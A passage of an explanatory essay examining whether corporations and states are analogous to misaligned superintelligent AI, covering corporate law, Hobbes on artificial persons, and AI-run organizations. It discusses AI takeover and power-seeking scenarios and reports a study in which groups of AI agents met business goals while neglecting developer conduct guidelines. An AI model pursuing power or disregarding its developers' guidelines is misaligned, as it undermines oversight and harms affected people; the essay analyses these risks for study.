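# Where the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI fails for organizations run by AI

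## What does it mean to call a corporation an artificial intelligence?

Many writers have compared corporations to artificial intelligence (AI), claiming that large companies and states already are the powerful artificial agents that some AI researchers fear building, with goals that differ from those of the people around them. The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have each presented a version of this idea to a wide audience. It alarms some people and reassures others.

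Corporations resemble artificial intelligence in some ways. People create them, and they can outlive their founders, pursue profit year after year and build things that no employee could build alone. How much this resemblance implies depends on the meaning of a few terms from company law and AI research. The argument can go wrong if one of those terms changes meaning partway through.

### What a corporation is in law

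A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, able to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Stewart Kyd published the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793 and 1794, and later lawyers copied his definition. As quoted in an old law dictionary under *Corporation*, Kyd described a body of many individuals with a name of its own, "having perpetual succession under an artificial form", and with "a capacity of acting in several respects as an individual". This capacity included holding and transferring property, taking on obligations, suing and being sued, enjoying privileges, and exercising political rights that depend in extent on the institution's design. In *Thomas v. Dakin* (1839), a New York court gave much the same list as the essence of a corporation.

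Kyd's definition separates the company from the people in it. If a company borrows money, the debt belongs to the company, and the House of Lords confirmed in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co.* (1897) that a company's liabilities are distinct from those of its owners. A related rule, limited liability, caps an investor's loss at the amount invested, and it came later than the company's separate legal status. From 1844 ordinary people in Britain could register a company by a simple procedure, but its members had unlimited liability for its debts until Parliament changed the rule for larger companies in 1855. Under limited liability, passive shareholders in a company that does great harm can lose their shares but usually nothing more.

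A state creates a corporation through a charter, which is a legal act or document, and the corporation's legal ending is called dissolution. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court called a corporation an artificial being "existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter confers. He counted immortality among the most important of them. A corporation has perpetual succession, meaning that it continues as its members come and go, so in principle it can last forever, as long as the state that created it allows.

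### Agents, goals and misalignment

The other terms come from AI research. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, borrows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through actuators". This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Writers on AI risk usually mean something narrower. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as one that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A goal in this sense is a state of affairs that the agent works to bring about, trying another way when one fails.

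A corporation need not be conscious to count as an artificial intelligence. In *How to Count AIs*, an article on how the law should identify AI systems, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call their approach behaviourist. They look for entities that act as if they were rationally pursuing coherent goals, and leave open whether those entities have an inner life. Kuipers takes the same view of companies. In his account, a company has goals, plans and resources, keeps its knowledge in databases, memos and above all its employees' heads, and reaches conclusions through business procedures. He doubts that it is conscious in any meaningful sense, and he denies that it has a conscience.

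A company's goal is less clear than it seems. The usual answer is profit, or shareholder value, as the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Kuipers reads American case law as looser, allowing directors to weigh the interests of employees, customers and the surrounding community if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. The people inside a company also have their own motives. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI-safety ideas, gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company because he fears personal legal liability. So the goal an observer would infer from a company's conduct can differ from the goal in its documents.

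An agent is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from what the people it affects, or the people nominally in charge of it, want. These two groups can disagree. A cigarette maker that sells as many cigarettes as its shareholders hope is well aligned with its owners but badly aligned with its customers' health. Critics of corporations are mostly concerned with misalignment of the second kind, while AI researchers worry a good deal about misalignment with the people nominally in charge, since developers may fail to give an AI system the goals they intended.

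*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several current definitions of misalignment. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, and Leonard Dung defines it as a mismatch between a system's goals and the ones its designers want it to have. Thorstad points out that these definitions are easy to meet. A system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would not be dangerous. Arguments that AI will cause catastrophe require much more severe misalignment, such as an agent that gives much too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or one that values some other goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh that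 harm. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments show AI systems will be misaligned to that degree.

This distinction matters for companies as much as for machines. Almost every organization is misaligned in the green-tea sense. It takes much more evidence to show that a company would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve its goals.

A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes forms based on speed, on the number of minds working together and on quality of thought. The comparison with corporations relies on the number of minds. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI becomes an especially serious problem once its abilities far exceed those of humans, because it will then seek resources, power and its own preservation with great skill.

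### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the comparison runs like this:

1. Corporations act on goals.
2. They outperform any individual human.
3. Their goals differ from human welfare.
4. So people already live with misaligned superintelligences.
5. So people can read off from corporations what superintelligent AI will do.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about organizations, and evidence can count for or against each of them. Step 4 combines them, and its conclusion follows only if the words keep the same meaning throughout. A company that designs a better airliner than any one engineer could has outperformed individuals at a particular task, which is far less than outperforming the best humans at nearly everything. A company whose goals differ from human welfare is misaligned in some sense, but perhaps only a weak one.

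Step 5 differs from the earlier steps because it moves from a familiar member of a class to an unfamiliar one, and it depends on the causes of corporate behaviour carrying over to machines. Someone could accept everything up to step 4 without accepting step 5. Kuipers does not draw the inference. He regards companies as intelligent artificial agents and thinks that many of them behave irresponsibly, though none has to, but he believes the risk of robots taking over the world is very small. Arbital disputes the inference directly by listing differences: a machine might think much faster than any human, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and improve its own algorithms. A company can do none of this as long as it consists of people.

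Step 5 also leaves open which lesson to draw. A reader who thinks companies have done far more good than harm will conclude that superintelligent AI is tolerable, and one who thinks of tobacco companies will conclude the opposite. Both assume that companies are a good guide to superintelligent AI.

People make the same argument about states. Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man in 1651. The law dictionary that reproduces Kyd's definition reports that jurists attributed to nations "an understanding and will peculiar to themselves", and that Justice James Iredell thought the United States might count as a corporation in a wide sense. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same category as companies. States make step 2 look stronger because they command armies and collect taxes. Unlike a company, a sovereign state has no higher authority that grants its charter and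 can revoke it.

### Organizations run by AI

The comparison so far has treated companies and AI systems as separate, but they can also combine. An organization is AI-run if AI systems make most of its decisions and do most of its work, regardless of who legally owns it. A bank whose software scores loan applications uses AI but is not AI-run if human managers set the lending policy and overrule the scores.

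The boundary between the two is a matter of degree. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes a few companies without human workers appearing in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, with human boards that act somewhat like management. Many firms then keep a human board and some human employees but have effectively no human managers, and cheap robots take over the remaining physical work only in the late 2030s. Firms at that middle stage would already fit the definition of an AI-run organization. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* goes further and describes an "AI-only firm", a network of specialized AI agents under a central one, with no human employees. In 2012, Kuipers imagined a more extreme case, a corporation, perhaps in finance, without human workers or even human shareholders.

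Humans can own an organization that AI runs. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form for this, the "A-corp". Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and no act would legally count as the A-corp's without a digital certificate held by an AI manager. AI-run organizations could exist even if no jurisdiction adopted the proposal. Delaware, the leading American state for incorporation, requires directors to be human, but a board of people who sign whatever the AI recommends would satisfy that rule and leave the AI in charge. An AI-run organization could also be something other than a corporation, such as a criminal enterprise of AI agents with no charter.

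An organization of AI agents can behave differently from a single AI system answering one person's questions. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the term "AI Organizations" for groups of AI agents that take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. They gave such groups, and single agents built on the same model, ten consulting tasks modelled on enforcement actions by American federal agencies and two software tasks. On average, the groups met the business goals better but followed the developer's conduct guidelines less closely. The groups were small simulated teams, far from a working company, but the result is reason enough not to infer an organization's conduct from that of its model.

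*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) treats groups of AI agents as functionally similar to human organizations because they too must divide work, coordinate it and keep up routines. It does not claim that they are organizations in the legal, sociological or moral sense. An AI-run organization, as defined here, also holds or controls resources and deals with the outside world.

An AI model is a fixed product of training, and an instance is one running copy of it. Many instances of the same model can run at once, each with its own task. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that an instance changes during a conversation while the model stays the same. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

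### Six limits on human organizations

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) contains the observation that the obstacles which stop human firms from growing without bound seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI. The remark concerns the size of firms, but one can ask the same about the harm that organizations do. Six limits bear on it:

1. Need for staff: an organization acts through people, who can refuse or leave.
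2. Shared fate: the people who own and run it live in the world that it affects.
3. Internal division: its members have aims of their own and do not always pull together.
4. Slowness: it cannot decide faster than the people who decide for it.
5. Legal control: a state can charter it, punish it and dissolve it.
6. Mortality: organizations go bankrupt, merge into others or fall apart.

The point about mortality comes from Kuipers, who says that corporations have no fixed lifespan but can starve or be devoured. The other five appear in some form in Arbital. An AI-run organization might escape several of them.

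That might change the kind of danger, or only its size. If only the size changes, an AI-run tobacco company would be a larger and faster tobacco company, and familiar remedies such as lawsuits and strikes would need more force behind them. The history of corporations would remain a fair guide, and something like step 5 would survive. But several of those remedies depend on the limits. A strike hurts a firm because it needs its workers, and the threat of prison deters managers because they fear it. Against an organization without workers or managers, these remedies would fail regardless of the force behind them, and the corporate record would mislead people where they most want guidance. Arbel and colleagues offer one reason to doubt this conclusion: AI systems need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so a court that can seize those things still has leverage over them.

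## What have people used the comparison to argue?

People compared organizations to machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He warned that a society that hands its decisions to such organizations or to machines of metal will get the right answers only if it asks the right questions. He also recalled the fairy tales in which someone with three wishes has to be very careful what to wish for. His warning applied equally to organizations and metal machines, but later writers have mostly used the comparison to argue that one deserves more worry than the other.

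### Opposite lessons from the same premises

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says that people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences draw different lessons from the comparison, mostly along political lines. Some see corporations as a clear threat that society should control much more tightly or even destroy. Others credit corporations with much of the growth in wealth and well-being over the past couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects, and see no reason to fear AI if this is what misaligned superintelligence does. Still others think society controls corporations well enough, and hope to learn from that how to control AI.

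Some people use the comparison to argue that AI will be dangerous in the way corporations are, and others use it to argue that AI is no worse than what people already live with. Someone who dislikes corporations can make either argument, so a person's view of corporations does not determine their view of AI.

Chiang made the deflationary argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), a BuzzFeed News essay. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Such a machine could solve problems that no human could, yet would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Chiang called this missing ability insight, and he thought corporations already lacked it. A company's leaders may have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and presses them to replace their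 own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. He concluded that technologists had imagined "a devil in their own image". He accepted that their fear was probably sincere, but thought it reflected their own attitudes rather than a real threat. He worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and wanted companies to recognize the consequences of their behaviour and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it.

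Kuipers had reached a similar position five years earlier. Leaving robots aside, he described a possible future in which humans and companies compete as two species and humans end up like chickens or dairy cows, subjugated but in no danger of extinction. He thought people could avoid this. He ruled out getting rid of corporations, so he looked for ways to make them responsible members of society. The law enforces some responsibilities, and social pressure enforces others by making people feel shame and guilt. In his account a company has no conscience, so this pressure presumably has to work on the humans inside it.

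Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote speech to the Chaos Communication Congress that December. He argued that every company ends up pursuing revenue, whatever it officially makes, because without revenue it will go bust or fall to a bigger rival. His example was the car industry. Together with oil, road-building and insurance firms, it has reshaped towns and laws, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

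Stross credited regulation with making cars safer, but he saw two ways it fails. Regulators often come from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. Rules can also arrive too late. The European Union did not require websites to warn visitors about cookies until 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people. Stross expected regulation to work even worse against AI that changes faster than the law can follow. He used the comparison to raise alarm, but his reasons were unusual. He dismissed the Singularity, the moment at which self-improving AI is supposed to transform the world, as religion in disguise, and he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI. He worried instead about software that optimizes itself in ways people cannot understand.

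*My cover story in Jacobin on AI* is also alarming, but companies matter in it as protectors of a dangerous AI. In response to the common claim that people could simply unplug such an AI, the post argues that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. This argument would work even if companies and AI systems had nothing in common.

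Two other writers started from nearly the same view of companies and came to opposite conclusions. In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on the blog Quiet Babylon, Tim Maly granted that profit-seeking firms have broadly added a lot of value to the world, but held that they also do serious harm and are very good at getting what they need. He suggested that profit was for a long time close to human good, though not the same thing. In his account, companies made money through new products and better living for their customers until they became able to reshape the planet to suit themselves, and then did that instead. Maly presented this as a hasty thought and warned that the history of colonialism, racism and sexism makes any claim about the benefits of profit hard to defend.

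*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, likewise describes corporations as sociopaths that have done both great damage and great good, but its forecast is optimistic. It predicts that company boards, which already delegate power, will delegate more of it to computers until machines run the firms. The first superintelligent machines will be expensive, so they will have to cover their cost by serving customers under the existing rules. In this forecast, the world will be much as it is now, with cheaper goods and more leisure.

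The disagreement is over whether making a profit will continue to require serving people. Companies' record so far cannot settle this, because in Maly's story they also serve their customers until they have the power to do otherwise. The Edge essay includes a similar reservation, predicting that intelligent machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while".

### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

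The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi widened the comparison from companies to whole social systems. Their essay for *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), responded to an internet joke that draws a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, as a shoggoth. Shoggoths are monsters from a 1931 novel by H. P. Lovecraft, artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have long lived among such monsters, in the form of markets and bureaucracies. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi had already argued that the Singularity happened in the past, as the industrial revolution, and had described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems with an implacable drive to expand.

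Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, argued that markets, bureaucracies and language models each condense more knowledge than any person could hold. In a market, a maker of car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined. A state sorts people's varied lives into a few general categories so that it can tax and organize them, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. All of these systems lose detail, and someone who loses a job to economic change or falls into the wrong official category may well find the system monstrous. Farrell concluded that people who understand this can stop worrying about the Singularity, because machine-learning systems will rise up against humanity no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies have.

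Chiang and Stross assume that companies pursue goals, but Farrell denies that markets, bureaucracies or language models are intelligent or make choices on their own behalf. He therefore rejects step 1 of the argument set out earlier, at least for these systems. He is calm about an AI uprising even though he thinks the older systems often bring out the worst in people.

Farrell and Shalizi have since extended this view. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they called talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they turned to organizations and disagreed with Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who had predicted that a chief executive would be able to say "jump" and have up to millions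 of AI agents obey in unison.

Farrell and Shalizi object that an official does much more than carry out orders. In the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians, and the two have no common measure. Optimization cannot supply one, so people have to settle such conflicts politically, at every level of the organization. Statistical models also trade accuracy in rare cases for good average performance, and they may give no warning when a rare case comes up. Farrell and Shalizi therefore deny that AI can replace bureaucracy wholesale. They tentatively bet that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will not be as easy to control as its supporters hope and its critics fear.

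This is a good reason to doubt that AI-run organizations would work smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will exist, because an organization can be run by AI and still make its trade-offs badly. People may also hand over the work before the systems are ready. One of the two asked someone close to DOGE, Musk's project for cutting the American government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and that most of the posts would have to be cut anyway.

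It is also harder to deny that AI systems have agency when developers build them to pursue tasks. The groups of AI agents that Shen and colleagues tested met their business goals and neglected the conduct guidelines, and they did not need intentions in any deep sense to do so.

### Does likeness show that a danger is unreal?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies and future AI systems are alike, because both are optimization processes, which push relentlessly towards one result. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, politics for electability and capitalism for money. But if two things are alike because they work in the same way, the existence of one is no reason to doubt that the other will exist. Stars run on fusion, for example, and that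 is no reason to think engineers will never build a fusion power plant.

Alexander also objected to Chiang's psychological explanation, which in effect accused technologists of attributing their own faults to others. He showed how easy such explanations are to invent by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because superstars like Einstein suck resources away from the humanities. He added that Chiang had the history wrong, because Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the theory before the technology industry took an interest in it.

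Several readers commented that Alexander had missed the subject of the essay, which they thought was capitalism, with Musk's fears as a way of looking at it. One added that the two worries belong together because amoral companies are the most likely to build a dangerous AI. A later remark by Chiang supports their reading of the essay. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are "best understood as fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology" (University of Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

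The readers' defence works for most of the essay. Chiang's complaint about Google's market power stands whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. But he also wrote that the fear of superintelligent AI does not reflect a real threat, and the comparison with companies doesn't support that claim. One of his two other arguments for it was that the notion of superintelligence is so vague that it fits a kindly genie or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems as well as it fits a conqueror.

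The other objection was that a mind cleverer than ours should have the insight to reconsider a disastrous plan. Alexander's example of Facebook answers this well. Its employees know that users enjoy meaningful relationships offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A machine could likewise understand what people value and have no reason to care.

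Yudkowsky's Arbital entry lists ways that arguments from this comparison go wrong. He says that treating a company as a typical superintelligence commits the "noncentral fallacy" of judging an untypical member of a category as if it were typical. When each side of a dispute picks the category that favours its own forecast, he calls it "reference class tennis". He describes the argument that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations as "precedented therefore harmless", a mistake he groups with arguments that could make even a supernova sound safe. He also says that people who call corporations the real danger are derailing the discussion, unless they have first argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

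Chiang is only partly guilty of derailing, since he gave reasons for doubting superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi are not guilty of it, because they argue that the models are not agents, which is the kind of argument Yudkowsky asks for. Yudkowsky's charges also apply only to the extent that the differences between companies and superintelligences matter for the question at hand. A critic who thinks those differences are unimportant may be wrong about the facts but has not committed a fallacy.

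### Does the case for AI catastrophe prove too much?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a deflationary argument that avoids most of these charges. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, she does not argue that AI must be harmless because companies are. She takes the standard argument for catastrophe, puts "corporation" in place of "AI", and looks at what comes out:

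1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable.
2. If people build superhuman corporations with goals, the outcomes those corporations aim at will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Most goals give an agent a reason to seize control of everything, and even values similar to ours could produce a future with almost nothing of value in it. Goals that are useful for a time and ruinous later, such as maximizing revenue, are easy to find. And nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goal they intend.
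3. Corporations with bad goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. They might do it fast, through some overwhelming ability, or gradually, as their greater intelligence brought them more and more power and resources.

The argument's conclusion is that the future will very likely be bad. Some of the supporting reasons apply only to AI, such as those about machine-learning training, but Grace does not think the argument depends on them.

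Hardly anyone believes the conclusion about corporations. Corporations cause problems, but governments and other organized groups more or less contain them, and many people are glad that corporations exist. Grace infers that the argument proves too much. She expects people to reply that companies consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. If so, she says, the original argument has to include those points and show that they hold for corporations but not for AI.

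This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that if an argument leads to a false conclusion in one case, then one of its premises is false there or a premise is missing. It does not show which premise is at fault, or that the conclusion is false in the other case. Grace claims no more than this. She regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her challenge is strongest against people who infer catastrophe from goals and ability alone. Someone who adds that no human inside the system could refuse to go along has supplied one of the missing premises. That premise is false for an AI tool in an ordinary company, but much closer to true for an organization in which AI does most of the work.

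The conclusion about corporations may also be true. Step 3 allows for a slow loss of control, and Kuipers and Maly both describe something like this as possible or already under way. The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about companies of the size and ability that have existed, but it is weaker evidence about far more capable ones.

Another objection is to comparing AI with companies rather than governments. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the worst risks come from the most powerful AI systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organizations, which have a much worse record. In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recount, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests, the central authorities took crops based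 on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. The Edge essay is relaxed about companies, but it predicts that superintelligent machines in charge of governments would be much more hazardous, because governments write their own laws and compete by means that include war and murder.

Grace's substitution yields a more believable conclusion if it uses states instead of companies. No state has ended humanity, so the objection to "very likely" still applies, but few people would call the risks from states minor.

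### What each use needs to be true of AI-run organizations

Chiang's claim that corporations are the real danger is true of AI-run companies only if they would do harm because they are companies. In that case, antitrust law and better regulation would deal with the AI as well. The claim fails if the same systems would do as much damage in a ministry or a criminal network, where nobody answers to shareholders. Chiang's remedy also requires somebody in the company who can have second thoughts, and Kuipers's requires somebody who can feel ashamed.

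The Edge essay's optimism depends on AI-run firms needing human customers. As long as a firm must sell things to people to pay for its computers, it has a reason to please them. But it could also sell to other AI-run firms. If enough of the economy worked that way, profits could grow without making people better off, much as Maly imagined, without any firm breaking a law.

The controls society uses on companies would have to work on something other than human beings if they were to control AI. Fines might work, but prison and employees who leak documents out of conscience would not, unless humans still held important positions. The controls would also have to be fast enough, and Stross doubts that they are even now.

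Stross's alarm also depends on his view that companies behave as they do because they pursue revenue, which an AI-run firm would do too. If much corporate wrongdoing instead comes from the greed or cowardice of individual managers, a firm without human managers might behave better than its human-run rivals. The experiment by Shen and colleagues gives a little evidence against this possibility.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument depends on people continuing to make the hard trade-offs inside organizations, despite what enthusiasts promise. Grace's depends on the restraints she names in companies. The good record of companies is no evidence about AI-run organizations if they have no human members who object and are smarter and more coherent than any company. People disagree about how coherent human companies are, and some philosophers doubt that a company can have goals of its own.

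## Can a corporation or a state be an agent in its own right?

The argument from corporations to superintelligent AI begins with the claim that corporations act on goals. The argument fails if a company is only a name for many people who each act on their own goals. Ordinary speech does not settle whether companies have goals of their own, because people say that a company wants to enter a new market but also that a house wants a coat of paint.

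Thomas Hobbes had the same difficulty with the state. States make laws and declare war, but an observer sees only particular people doing these things. Hobbes published his answer in 1651, and writers on group agency still dispute it.

### How a multitude becomes one person

Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by asking why, if life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside, we should not say that a watch has an artificial life. He compared the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. He then described the state as an artificial man, made by people and out of people, with sovereignty as its soul.

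Hobbes needed more than the image of a machine to explain how thousands of people can act as one. In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he used terms from the theatre and the law courts. The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask. For Hobbes, an "actor" is anyone who speaks or acts for another, and an "author" is someone who has given the actor the right to do so and is responsible for the result. If a merchant authorizes an agent to buy a ship, the agent signs but the merchant owes the money. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces the idea to Roman law, under which a shipowner could be liable for what his captain did.

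Chapters 16 and 17 apply this to a whole population:

1. People without a government are a multitude with many wills. Nothing that some of them do counts as the act of them all.
2. Each agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to the same man or assembly, on condition that the others do likewise.
3. Each thereby becomes an author of whatever that man or assembly does for the common peace and safety.
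4. Because one representative now speaks for everyone, the multitude counts as one person. Its unity comes from the representative, since the people themselves are as various as before.
5. That person is the commonwealth, or state. The man or assembly who "bears" it is the sovereign.

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considered why people need a common power to live together when bees and ants do not. He thought that bees and ants agree by nature because their common good is the same as their private good. People, he argued, compete for honour and think themselves wiser than their rulers, and their agreement is artificial.

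The state is distinct from the sovereign, though Skinner finds that even good commentators confuse them. The sovereign holds an office, and the power that goes with it belongs to the state. But the state cannot use that power by itself, and without a sovereign it is, in Hobbes's phrase, "but a word". It cannot even appoint its own representative, because authorizing someone is itself an act. Skinner illustrates the idea of bearing a person with the tradesmen in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who have a tinker play the part of a wall, which can speak only through him.

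Hobbes had a political purpose. Supporters of Parliament such as Henry Parker argued that the people, taken as a body, were greater than the king, because his power came from them. Hobbes replied that the people are a body only through their sovereign, so there is no second body to overrule him. Hobbes also held that subjects authorize everything the sovereign does, so anyone who complains of the sovereign is complaining of himself. Much of his theory's appeal to absolute rulers came from its claim about which groups can act.

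Hobbes extended a legal idea about corporations to the state. Skinner quotes a work earlier than *Leviathan* in which Hobbes remarked that the charters of corporations declared them "one person in law" and that nobody had noticed the same of a commonwealth. He saw a corporation as the same sort of artificial person as the state, but one that could harm the state from within. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, on the things that weaken a state, he complained of the great number of corporations and called them lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, "like wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man".

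### A person by fiction

Scholars still dispute what kind of person Hobbes's state is. Hobbes wrote that people can attribute actions to someone or something "Truly or by Fiction". Skinner took fiction to cover characters such as Agamemnon on the stage, whose deeds nobody believes happened. Because the state's laws are real, Skinner grouped it with hospitals and bridges, which cannot act but have overseers who act for them. He called such things "purely artificial persons". For example, a bridge truly has the income that its authorized overseer collects.

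The 1651 text is awkward for Skinner, because it lists the church, the hospital and the bridge among things that people represent "by Fiction". He thought the phrase misleading and relied on Hobbes's later Latin version, which drops it. The political theorist David Runciman replied in 2000 that the state is a person by fiction. On his reading, people can truly attribute an action only to someone able to authorize it, and neither a bridge nor a state can do that. Brito Vieira reports in *Making Up and Making Real* that Skinner has since adopted this view. She defends it too, but denies that it makes the state unreal. She uses "fiction" to mean treating one thing as if it were another. People who believe that the covenant binds them will obey, pay taxes and expect their neighbours to do the same, and their conduct makes the state real.

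Others reject both readings. Hobbes said that nobody can represent things like bridges before there is a civil government, since the overseer's authority depends on property and law. If persons of that sort exist only once there is a state, it seems the state itself could not be one. *Leviathan Inc* (2021) proposes instead that the sovereign represents each member individually, and that the members become one person because they share a representative. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes’s Definition of a Commonwealth*, objects that a commonwealth is more than its legal personality because it also includes the flesh-and-blood multitude.

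If the sovereign represents the members individually, the state's acts are ultimately the members' own, and a corporation might likewise be a convenient way of speaking about its shareholders. If the state is instead a person by fiction, its debts and treaties belong to the state itself rather than to the ruler or the ruled. This reading fits modern companies better, since a company's debts are not its shareholders' debts. On both readings, a human being or an assembly of human beings does the thinking, and the artificial person has no mind of its own.

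### States and corporations as earlier machines

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023), a book about AI, starts from Hobbes's automaton. Runciman argues that for hundreds of years people have been building artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, namely states such as Britain and corporations such as BP. He says these have made people richer and longer-lived but could also kill everyone. He calls the transformation they brought about the First Singularity, so any transformation by AI would be the second.

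Runciman argues that states and corporations can act in the world. He does not claim that states think, and some machines, such as thermostats, act without thinking. He is also wary of group minds on political grounds, because people have often used a group's supposed opinion to silence its members. But he doubts that anyone can explain the power of modern states without granting them some quality that their members lack, and he finds that quality in replication. The modern state works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, and it keeps working when the people in it change. Ancient Rome was powerful, but nobody could copy it in this way, so he does not count it as a robot.

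Kirkus Reviews called the book thoughtful and learned, and concluded from it that AI is unlikely to master the world without the help of corporations and governments. Eagleton (2023) was scathing in *David Runciman's armchair politics*. He doubted the history, pointing out that feudalism also spread across much of the globe and that the British and Bolivian states are hardly copies of each other. He also objected to the "we" in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, because Indians under British rule and Native Americans handed over nothing. He argued that the liberal state was never an independent machine because it served a particular class by opening markets and securing cheap labour.

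This objection also applies to Hobbes. He allowed that a sovereign can gain power by conquest as well as by agreement, but as Skinner notes, he never explained how a conquered population becomes one person. Authorization explains state power least well where that power has been most brutal. It would also be a poor explanation if AI-run organizations came to control things that people depend on without anyone's agreement.

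Eagleton's main complaint is that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". If that were all it meant, a choir would be as artificial as a chatbot, and the comparison with AI would be uninformative. Replication and the ability to act partly answer this, since a choir has little of either, but they don't show that a state or company has aims that differ from those of the people running it. If it only carries out the wishes of its ruling class, as Eagleton thinks, it is a tool, and the danger comes from those who use it.

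### A court that disagrees with its judges

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known case that a group can have aims and judgements of its own. They define an agent much as writers on AI risk do, as something that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals, whether or not it is conscious. A group qualifies if its members organize it to do this reasonably well. That includes avoiding flat contradictions, since an agent that believes a bridge is both safe and unsafe cannot sensibly decide whether to cross it.

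Hobbes thought that an assembly could form a single will by majority vote. If five members vote yes and eight vote no, he reasoned, the five yeses cancel five of the noes, and the remaining three noes speak for the whole assembly. He noticed that a tie, or a rule that lets any member veto the rest, can leave an assembly unable to decide. He did not consider that an assembly might contradict itself when it votes on several connected questions.

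Suppose three judges are hearing a breach of contract claim. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

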